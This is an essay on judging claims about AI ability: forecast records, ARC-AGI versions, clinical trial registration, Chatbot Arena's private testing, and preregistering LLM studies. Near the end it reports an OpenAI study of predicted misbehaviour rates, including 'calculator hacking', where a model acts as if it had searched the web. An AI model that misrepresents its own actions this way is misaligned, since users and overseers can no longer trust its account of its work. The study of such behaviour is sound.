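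In December 2026 the deadline is still about thirteen months away, and the result may depend on how the judges read "Nobel-caliber". Benjamin Todd writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, in September 2026, but that formal validation could take several years. The judges would have to decide whether a mathematical result can count as Nobel-caliber when there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, whether the discovery is "paradigm-shifting", and whether it involved little or no human help. They could reasonably go either way on all three points.

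The terms of a bet from August 2026 are much less ambiguous. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 that it won't. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count.

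### Which way the forecasts erred

A handful of bets can't show whether people generally expect too much or too little of models, because bettors are unusual and choose their own questions. Forecasting panels that ask many people the same questions are better evidence.

The largest early forecasting effort was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made and discussed forecasts over four months (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later reported that the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025, while the AI experts had given it 8.6%. The result favours the AI experts by 1.9 bits on the measure that Christiano and Yudkowsky used.

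Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts, published in October 2026, shows the same pattern across more questions.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
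| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026, not yet formally validated when Todd wrote |

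According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly, since what they predicted for the next six months usually happened within six to eighteen months.

Todd traces his errors to two causes. Progress sped up in 2024, and he gave too much weight to the chance that it would return to the older, slower trend. He also misread the scale. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, and a forecaster who adds two points each time will fall far behind. Both causes affect many forecasts at once, so the six rows in the table aren't independent confirmations.

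Forecasters have not always underestimated progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts for two other benchmarks were fairly close, and the only large miss was a 20-point underestimate on the security test Cybench. These respondents expected more by the end of 2025 than Todd did for a year later, so forecasts depend a great deal on who makes them. Forecasters have also expected too much. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), they gave a win during 2023 a 90% chance, but it didn't happen.

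AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four of five settled predictions as failures, all of them too optimistic. However, it selects the most prominent predictions. The failures include predictions that radiologists would become obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce, while the one success was a prediction of olympiad gold. Todd likewise found that forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. People have mostly overestimated how soon AI would change workplaces but underestimated scores on tests of reasoning, so claims that models will keep failing a reasoning test have a poor record.

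### When the goalposts move

Sceptics whose forecasts of model failure prove wrong are often accused of moving the goalposts. The accusation is fair if they changed the criterion for the same claim after seeing the result, but not if they gave up that claim and set a new test for a new one. Telling these cases apart requires a dated record of both the claim and the criterion.

Taelin's puzzle is a borderline case. He first posted a seven-token puzzle and then offered the prize for twelve tokens, and readers accused him of moving the goalposts. He replied that the first puzzle was only an example and that it hadn't occurred to him that people would take it as the challenge. That reply alone would not have answered the charge, because he would have kept his claim of "never" while making the test harder. But he also wrote that his original statement was "absolutely wrong", because there are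 only 4^7 = 16,384 seven-token puzzles, few enough to list every answer in a prompt. He therefore withdrew the original claim and made a new one, and he paid the prize when an entrant met the new criterion.

Taelin also predicted that no GPT would ever solve 20-token puzzles without running code. He wrote this before anyone won, so it remains a fair claim to test. The Manifold market on GPT-5 uses puzzles of at least 20 tokens, but it also requires the model to work from the wording of the original post, so a failure there would not support his prediction, which allows any prompt.

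Optimists also change the criteria for success. Alexander claimed victory early by counting images of robots when the prompts specified people, which loosened the criterion after he had seen what the model could draw. Marcus was not changing the terms when he denied that compositionality was solved, because he was not a party to the bet and had never agreed that five prompts would settle the question. His position would be stronger if he had said beforehand what evidence would settle it.

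### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The longest-running dispute about shifting standards concerns ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. A winner of the 2024 and 2025 ARC competitions told the newsletter Roko's Basilisk that children can often solve the puzzles easily. Chollet argued that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, and that a program that matched people on ARC could learn a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations.

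| Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | Best models without a harness, late 2024 | 18% |
| 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a search harness, late 2024 | 53.6% |
| 1 | OpenAI's o3, December 2024 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation |
| 2 (March 2025) | o3, spring 2025 | About 3% |
| 2 | Winner of the 2025 competition | 24.0% |
| 2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | 84.6% |
| 3 (March 2026) | Leading models at launch | Below 1% |

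The first two rows come from *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, which puts human accuracy at 85%. The competition result comes from ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the tests. Competition entries have to run on limited hardware, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the large commercial models.

Chollet made a testable prediction before version 2 came out. His December 2024 post on o3's result called it a genuine breakthrough but said that o3 might score under 30% on the new version, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. He was right about o3. His prediction about people is harder to judge, since those ARC Prize tested averaged about 60%, though each puzzle was solved by at least two of them.

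The dates suggest that ARC Prize didn't, for the most part, replace version 1 of ARC because models had started to do well on it. Chollet had already listed among ARC's weaknesses, in his 2019 paper, that nobody had established its validity as a measure of intelligence. About two weeks before the o3 announcement, ARC Prize reported that brute-force search could solve many of the puzzles and that a second version was coming. It likewise previewed version 3, in which the player explores small video games without instructions, in July 2025, when the best model scored about 16% on version 2.

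Critics have a better case against the claim behind the series. Chollet wrote in the o3 post that we will know general intelligence has arrived when people can no longer make tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. Replacing a beaten test is part of that criterion, so it isn't moving the goalposts. But no single result can refute the claim, because someone can always look for another task. The claim also encourages testers to keep the items that current models fail, which is the selection Bowman warned about. To make it testable, Chollet would have to specify how many people must search for such a task, and for how long, without finding one.

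Other critics question what the low scores measure. Mikel Bober-Irizar argued in 2024 that models failed more often on larger grids, which suggests they have trouble reading a long grid as text rather than finding the rule. In version 3, the score depends on the square of the model's efficiency compared with a person's. A model that takes ten times as many moves as the human to finish a level gets 1% for it, so a score below 1% doesn't mean the model solved almost nothing.

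### Saying beforehand what a pass would mean

Someone who said models would fail a test may reply, after a model passes it, that the test measured the wrong thing. This is sometimes true, because models can pass by memorising answers or by using a shortcut the designer missed, such as brute-force search on some ARC puzzles. But anyone can make this objection after any result.

Stating two probabilities in advance makes the reply checkable. One is the chance that a model *with* the ability passes, and the other is the chance that a model *without* it passes anyway. Suppose the claimant writes down 95% and 50%. Starting from even odds that the model has the ability, a failure lowers the probability to

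0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 9%

while a pass raises it only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50) ≈ 66%

Someone who claims that a model has a limitation can consistently treat a failure as strong evidence for the claim and a pass as weak evidence against it, but they can't treat a pass as no evidence. That would require a pass to be equally likely whether or not the limitation is real, and then a failure would be no evidence either.

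The claimant should also name the shortcuts they suspect, prepare a second test that rules them out, and promise to give up the claim if a model passes both tests. They can publish an encrypted copy of the second test, as First Proof did with its answers. For image compositionality, a program could assemble 100 prompts from random objects, colours and positions, with one image per prompt and a pass mark of 80 correct images. A model that gets one image in ten right would probably have won Alexander's bet, but it would have practically no chance of passing this test.

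## What clinical trial registries did and did not fix

Stating success criteria in advance helps only if someone later checks the report against them. Medicine has been doing this the longest. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to publicly register clinical trials before starting them. Other researchers have since compared thousands of published trials with their registry entries, so there is good evidence about which kinds of selective reporting registration prevents.

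### Missing trials and switched outcomes

A disappointing trial may never be published. If twenty teams test a useless drug, about one of them will find a statistically significant difference by luck at the usual 5% level. If the other nineteen don't publish, readers see only that one result.

Researchers can also select within a trial. They are supposed to name a *primary outcome*, the result on which the trial will stand or fall, and then some secondary ones. If a treatment does nothing and the researchers measure *k* independent outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference is

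1 − 0.95^*k*

If a treatment has no effect, a trial that tests 14 independent outcomes at the 5% significance level has about a 51% chance of finding at least one significant result. Outcomes in the same patients tend to be correlated, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Researchers who see the data first can present the lucky outcome as the one they had meant to measure, which is called outcome switching. Until the early 2000s, the only direct evidence of outcome switching came from case reports, according to *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (2004).

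### What a registry entry contains

Two large registries, ClinicalTrials.gov in the United States and the ISRCTN Registry, opened in 2000. According to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a full entry includes the condition, the treatment, who may take part, the planned number of participants, the primary outcome and the key secondary outcomes. ClinicalTrials.gov also keeps old versions of each entry, so a reader can look up the version that was current on the day the trial began.

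In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring researchers to register a trial before it started if they wanted a paper on it considered for publication. In 2007 a US law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, required most later-stage trials of drugs and devices to be registered and to post summary results in the registry, normally within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome.

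Registration is prospective if it comes before the first patient enrols and retrospective if it comes later. A retrospective entry still reveals that the trial exists, but researchers may have written the outcomes to fit the data. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* examined 559 published trials and found that researchers had registered 92 of them only after the study was complete. Another 74 entries had no clear primary outcome. The registration date can also mislead, because researchers can add outcomes later. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 19 of 346 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov had a primary outcome that researchers added at least 30 days after the stated registration date.

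### Large heart trials before and after 2000

The most striking evidence for registries comes from 55 expensive trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published later. All of the later teams, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their trials before publication.

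Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to call that outcome the primary one, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, depending on whether the twelve include the two real successes. That range is close to the earlier 57%.

Much else changed around 2000, though. Kaplan and Irvin found that the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after), so the decline isn't explained by more trials comparing a new drug with an effective old one, which would make a benefit harder to show. Industry money doesn't explain it either, because companies helped to pay for, or supplied drugs to, 23 of the 25 later trials, which should if anything make positive results more likely. Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left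 less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become directly involved in most of the trials and may have chosen questions whose answers were uncertain.

The outcomes that trials measured also changed. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measurements such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to shift than death rates, and only four of the later trials used such a measurement. But among the trials that counted deaths or disease events, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, so the change in outcomes can't be the main reason for the decline.

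A more serious problem is that "registered" here means registered before publication. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov did not yet exist, so many teams probably registered after their trials had begun. Registration could still limit how they reported their results, but less than prospective registration would. And because none of the early trials were registered and all of the later ones were, the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes over the same period. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they cannot show that registration was the cause. Low success rates are also normal for very large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 of 120 showed a significant primary result in favour of the treatment.

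### Published outcomes against registered ones

Comparing a published article with its registry entry shows directly whether the primary outcome changed. Of 323 cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology trials published in leading journals in 2008, only 147 had a clear primary outcome registered before they ended. In 46 of those 147 (31%), the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. It was possible to tell what kind of result the change favoured in 23 cases, and in 19 of them it favoured a significant result.

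Later checks found much the same rate. The 2023 review of discrepancies pooled 70 such comparisons, covering 6,314 studies, and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. The rate did not detectably change with year of publication, so there is no sign that the problem is fading. But rates varied widely between comparisons, and many comparisons did not record whether the authors had disclosed the change, which matters because a disclosed change is harmless. The direction of the changes is also less certain than the 2008 figures suggest. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015), an earlier review, found that switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials where anyone had assessed this.

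### Fifty-eight letters to the editor

In *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), researchers based mainly at Oxford tried to correct outcome-reporting errors as well as count them. They examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in autumn 2015. For each trial, they looked for the last list of outcomes dated before the trial began, using the protocol (the detailed plan of the trial) if it was public and the registry entry if it wasn't. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, reporting guidelines that allow researchers to change their outcomes as long as the article says so, so the team counted every declared change as correct.

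The team still found that 24% of primary outcomes were missing or wrongly labelled, and that 45% of secondary outcomes did not appear. The articles also contained 365 new outcomes that were not identified as new. The team sent the journal a letter about each of the 58 trials with an undeclared discrepancy.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported correctly | New outcomes added silently | Letters sent | Letters published |
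|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 32 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 25 | 2 | 2 (online) |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 53 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 192 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 63 | 20 | 0 |

Editors at *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* replied that they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although both had published several unplanned outcomes per article. The *New England Journal* added that any interested reader could compare the documents, which had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial.

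The editors' one reasonable objection was that registry entries are often vague or out of date and the protocol is a better guide. But only 29 of the 67 trials had a publicly available protocol from before the trial began. For one trial in *Annals*, the team found three different lists of outcomes from the same period, two in registries and one in a protocol, so nobody can tell which one the researchers had committed to.

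A single missing secondary outcome was enough to trigger a letter, and the team did not judge whether the changes made treatments look better, so the letters do not show that 58 of the 67 trials misled their readers. It is more worrying that 13 trials failed to report a primary outcome anywhere.

Attempts to prevent discrepancies have had little success so far. The 2023 review describes a trial in which journals sent peer reviewers the registry information for the paper they were reviewing, and this made no detectable difference.

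Registration has not made all researchers publish their results. Of 544 malaria trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, 382 (70%) led to results in any form, according to *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials*. Because the trials were registered, anyone can see that results are missing for the other 162 and ask the researchers why.

### Accepting a study before its results exist

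Registration does not change journals' preference for positive results, which is one motive for selective reporting. Psychologists have tried to remove this motive with the *registered report*, in which reviewers judge the question and the methods, and the journal decides whether to publish, before anyone knows the results.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers and looked at the first hypothesis in each. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

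Researchers chose their own format, so the gap does not measure how much the format changes results. Psychologists may choose a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis, for example to repeat a famous experiment whose result they suspect is wrong. Such studies would produce fewer positive results in any format. Scheel and colleagues say only that reduced bias is a plausible factor.

The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. If a share *t* of hypotheses are true, and a study detects a true effect with probability *w* (its statistical power), the share of positive results should be about

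*t* · *w* + (1 − *t*) · 0.05

With a power of 80%, a common target, the expected share of positive results can't exceed 80% even if every hypothesis is true. To reach 96%, almost all of the psychologists' hypotheses would have to be true, and almost all of their experiments would have to detect the effect. A share of 44% is what one would expect if about half of the hypotheses were true.

### Twenty-seven versions of one model

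AI has a well-documented case of the same problem. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, with a 400-point lead meaning ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. The scores measure voters' preferences rather than reasoning as such, but companies advertise them widely.

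*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test many unreleased versions of a model on the site and publish only the score of the version they released. The researchers collected battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. Based on the answers, they attributed to Meta 27 versions tested on the main leaderboard shortly before the company released Llama 4. They attributed ten to Google and saw none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

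Picking the best of *N* scores inflates the result even if all the versions are identical. Each score has a random error with a standard deviation of about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000. Singh and colleagues approximate the average gain from picking the highest score as

*σ* · √(2 ln *N*)

where *σ* is that standard deviation. For 50 identical versions, this gives 17.7 points. The approximation runs high. The largest of 50 normally distributed errors is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, which makes the gain about 14 points. A model with that lead over an equal would seem to win about 52% of its battles.

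Choosing among real versions gains more because they differ from each other. In the paper's simulation, 20 versions produced a gain of about 50 points, although one of its summary boxes contradicts the main text by giving about 100 points for 10 versions. Arena replied that the simulated gain comes from the researchers' assumed spread in quality, not from anything on the site. It put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as new votes come in.

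Arena is right about the simulation, and the two sides are partly talking about different things. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 50 will score about 47 points above the average. About 43 of those points reflect voters' real preference for that version, and only 4 are luck. New votes remove the 4 points because they are independent of the votes used to choose the version. The other 43 are a real improvement at winning votes on this site, but a company that could test only once would miss them, and readers can't tell how many versions were tested to produce a score.

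In a small experiment on the live site, Cohere entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena pointed out that the error margins overlap. The experiment is less informative than it looks because it shows that small differences in rank mean little, which would be true without any private testing.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to limit each company to, for example, three at a time. Arena did neither. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, still lets companies test several versions and receive the results privately. A score based on votes cast before a model's release now counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This corrects for lucky scores but doesn't reveal how many versions a company tested. The programmer and blogger Simon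 Willison had already criticized Arena's first reply for not addressing companies' freedom to pick the best score and withdraw the rest.

Meta also listed a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released to the public. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit". In medicine, this would be like testing one drug against pain and another against fever, then reporting both results under one name.

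### What AI testing can borrow from medicine

People who claim that models have a limitation can select in the opposite direction. Suppose a model solves 30% of the problems in each of 27 kinds of puzzle, and a researcher tries ten problems of each kind. The chance of ten failures on any one kind is only 2.8%, but the chance that at least one of the 27 kinds produces a clean zero is

1 − (1 − 0.7^10)^27 ≈ 54%

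A paper about that kind alone would accurately report zero out of ten but infer a limitation that doesn't exist. The remedy is a complete list of the tests people started, including those they abandoned. Such a list made the missing malaria results visible. Arena already has one for its own site and could publish it. The first round of First Proof had no such list, so it gave no success rate.

Researchers testing a language model can easily fix the outcome in advance, as in a clinical trial, because their tests have equivalents of the primary outcome and its timing, such as the scoring rule and the number of attempts. Someone also needs to check that they followed the plan. COMPare found hundreds of undeclared changes in journals that had publicly endorsed the rules, so a conference or journal that asks for a registered plan should also pay someone to compare it with the paper, and should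 publish the findings.

The example of medicine is less helpful for preventing secret pilot runs. A clinical trial needs patients, staff and ethics approval, so it is hard to run one secretly and register it after seeing the result. A test of a language model can take an afternoon and cost a few dozen dollars. A researcher could privately try 27 kinds of puzzle, register a study of the one the model failed, and then rerun it as if for the first time. The registry entry would predate the official run and could be entirely accurate, even though the researcher already knew the result.

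A registry date is therefore weaker evidence for a test of an AI model than for a drug trial, unless something else rules out earlier runs. An independent organiser can rule them out by keeping the problems secret and running the models itself, as First Proof did from its second round on. Researchers can also do so by registering before the model is released. Because runs are quick and inexpensive, though, a sceptic can repeat the whole test within days if the paper includes its problems and prompts, whereas repeating a large heart trial takes years.

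The repeat has to come soon, because models change much faster than drugs. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print COMPare's letters. The treatments in those trials had not changed by then, but after five months "the best current model" is usually a different model. If the company has withdrawn the old model, outsiders can check the original claim only if the researchers saved and published every answer the model gave.

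## Preregistering a study for a model that does not yet exist

Registering a study doesn't stop a researcher from secretly trying it first on a model that is already available. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to prevent this. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then runs the deciding test on the first eligible model released. Outsiders can't have tried the experiment on that model beforehand, because they had no access to it. The method doesn't protect against a developer testing its own model, since its staff could have tried the experiment before release.

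P-hacking means trying different analyses until one produces a statistically significant result. Thomas and colleagues worry mainly about studies that use a language model as a measuring tool, for instance to classify thousands of texts. A small change to the prompt can change the classifications, and each new attempt takes very little effort.

### Two tasks in which every finding is false

Two tasks with known answers tested the method. In the first, a model labelled 100 peer reviews from a machine learning conference as written by a person or by AI. The reviews date from 2020, before public chatbots, so the true AI share should be 0%. In the second, a model compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, and the second day was lower in 49 of the 100 pairs. A dishonest researcher would want to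 find AI reviews in the first task and a successful diet in the second.

The team wrote 11 configurations, each a combination of prompt and settings. Some changed only how randomly the model chose its words, or gave it ten items at once. Others pushed the model towards the answer the team wanted, for example by suggesting that people might have switched to healthier food on the second day. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

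On 25 March 2026 the team registered the data, the configurations, these thresholds and the treatment of invalid answers. Eligible models were general-purpose conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, excluding small and specialised versions. They had to be released after the registration and listed on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Grok 4.20 came out six days after the registration and became the confirmatory model. The team also ran five later models as exploratory follow-ups: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

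With 14 earlier models added, the series had 20 models in order of release. For every successful hack, the team checked whether the same configuration also worked on the next model that gave valid answers.

| Comparison | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all models | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries, all models | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% |
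| Registered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 (85.7%) | about 49% to 97% |

The seven hacks in the registered test had worked on GPT-5.4, which came out too late to be included in the registered list of pilot models. Using GPT-5.4 doesn't seem to have helped the result, since the five hacks that had worked on its predecessor, GPT-5.3, all failed on Grok 4.20.

### Why some hacks still worked

Only one hack survived the registered test, the diary prompt with the most random choice of words. Grok 4.20 chose the second day in 57.9% of its valid answers, compared with 54% for GPT-5.4. This may be little more than noise, because the threshold is low. Tossing a coin for each of 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time.

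Of the 184 valid diary results, 44 (24%) crossed the threshold. After a successful hack, the next model crossed it in 12 of 44 cases (27%). Finding a configuration that worked on one model therefore hardly improved a researcher's chances on the next. But a registered plan would still have produced a false finding about a quarter of the time, so registration can't make up for a lenient threshold. Thomas and colleagues give 59% as the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level. Only two of the 184 results reach it, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and neither recurred on the next model.

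Searching helped more in the review task, where 12% of all valid results crossed the threshold, compared with 26% of those that followed a successful hack. Four of the six surviving hacks gave the model ten reviews at once, and these carried over from Gemini 3 Flash to Claude Opus 4.6 and then to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across both tasks, 7 of 11 hacks survived when the next model came from the same developer, compared with 11 of 56 when it came from another. This is weak evidence because the 11 same-developer cases involve two pairs of models, but it is a reason to register models from several developers.

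Some prompts also mislead many models in the same way. A diary prompt with worked examples crossed the threshold on four consecutive models from two developers. Registering such a prompt for the next model prevents the researcher from searching among prompts, but the measurement is still biased.

Thomas and colleagues also considered a researcher who cheats more cleverly, by registering the configuration that had the largest effect on the latest model or the one that has worked most often so far. At least 60% of those hacks still failed. The method could still find real effects. When the team resampled the diaries to create a true difference, testing on the next model detected it about as often as repeating the test on the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

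Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one successful hack, so someone who searched after a model's release could still have found one.

### When a failure disappears on the next model

In both tasks, the right answer is the same whichever model is used for measurement. A limitation claim, however, is about the model itself. If a registered failure doesn't recur in a newer model, the original failure may have been an artifact, or the newer model may have gained the ability.

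Suppose a model fails ten puzzles of some kind. A researcher registers a test of 100 new puzzles of that kind for the next eligible model, which solves 35. The researcher should then run the old model on the same 100 puzzles.

| Old model solves | New model solves | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 | 3 of 100 | Both models fail in this set-up |
| 2 of 100 | 35 of 100 | The new model is better, or the set-up suits it better |
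| 31 of 100 | 35 of 100 | The ten failures were bad luck or selection |
| 31 of 100 | 3 of 100 | The set-up probably doesn't suit the new model |

Re-running the old model can reveal that a score of zero was due to chance, but it can't reveal a faulty set-up. A prompt that caused the old model to fail will do so again, and the second row of the table will look like progress. The plan should therefore include a serious attempt to improve the old model's set-up, using separate practice puzzles. If its score then rises to 30, the limitation was in the set-up.

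The puzzles must also be new to both models. The newer model usually has a later training cutoff, so it may have trained on problems published after the older model's cutoff, and this contamination would look like a gain in ability. To avoid this, the researcher can register the code for a puzzle generator and draw the random seed only after the new model's release.

Someone who hopes to confirm a limitation has a motive to choose eligibility criteria that admit weak models. Thomas and colleagues recommend criteria that an outsider can check, such as a minimum benchmark score or a price range. For a claim about the best current models, the criteria should require the new model to score at least as well on a named benchmark as the model that failed. They should also specify whether a preview counts as a release, since a researcher with early access could run the test before the official release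 date.

Preregistering a study for a future model suits claims about a class of models or a design. If the claim is that one named model can't do something, the next model's result neither supports nor refutes it. Testing the named model on fresh problems is better. For a claim about a design, one more failure is modest evidence. A registered prediction that the next three eligible models will all score below 5% is a stronger test, because developers try to eliminate known failures, as Bowman noted, and the prediction could easily turn out wrong.

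### What a hash can prove

Researchers can also commit to a plan by publishing a cryptographic hash of it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The commonly used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single comma gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. A researcher can therefore publish the fingerprint now and the plan later. If the two match, the plan existed in exactly that form when the fingerprint was published.

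A short prediction needs random text added before hashing. Otherwise, anyone could hash "the model will score 0%", "the model will score 1%" and so on up to 100%, and see which hash matches.

The date on a preregistration has to come from someone other than the researcher, who can change the dates on their own files. *BMMS* (2026), a study of how models comply with policies, fixed its predictions in the analysis code before the runs. It calls them "stated predictions" rather than a registration, because no third party can verify that they stayed the same. A software project seeking funding on Manifund gets its timestamps from an independent authority. Its developer claims only that the software proves "the bar was locked first", not that the result is correct.

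Zhang (2026) preregistered a whole study this way in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. The study tested whether models could work out the laws of invented worlds. In one of them, force is proportional to velocity (*F* = *mv*), so a pushed block moves at full speed immediately and stops when the push ends. Models read 12 everyday descriptions of such events, inferred rules, rewrote the rules in a usable form and predicted what would happen in new situations.

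Before the main runs, Zhang put the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts for each world into one file. The file's header contained its hash, and a tag marked that version in the project's code history. Software recomputed the hash at every change. To correct a flaw, Zhang had to create a new version and leave the old one in place. The program also stopped if the provider returned an unexpected model name. An author could defeat the hash check by updating the hash along with the text, but anyone with a copy of the earlier version could expose the change.

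These locks don't show what happened before the researcher made them. Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which outsiders could already use, so the hash can't rule out earlier private trials. Some authors disclose earlier runs. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how evaluation choices alter rankings, froze its plan on 3 October 2026. According to the plan's record, one part of the study combines three training runs from before the freeze with ten added later.

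A hash also doesn't show how many other plans the researcher hashed. With ten yes-or-no predictions, a cheat could hash a file for each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes and later reveal only the one that came true. A public list of every registration under the researcher's name makes this much harder. Thomas and colleagues note that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate entries, while the Open Science Framework (OSF) makes entries public after a delay.

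A criterion fixed in advance can still be a poor one. In the *F* = *mv* world, Zhang counted 6 of 15 attempts as successes. GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made correct predictions in all five of its attempts, but three counted as failures because its list of rules was redundant or badly organised. Without that criterion, the total would have been 9 of 15. In the hardest world, where every quantity shrinks by 1% a second, all 15 attempts failed. With only five attempts per model, each model's true success rate could still be as high as 45%.

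### Predicting how a new model will behave

Developers can also record predictions about their own models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI for GPT-5.4 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour to predict how often each would occur in public use. They froze the predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their software after the model's release.

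The team had registered the hypothesis that its method would beat the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The results did not support this hypothesis (*p* = 0.66). The method beat forecasts from a set of deliberately difficult prompts, but only just (*p* = 0.047). The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

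Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates across three models. A forecast of no change would probably correlate strongly as well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. A prediction that the next model will fail should likewise have to be more accurate than a forecast that it will score the same as the last one.

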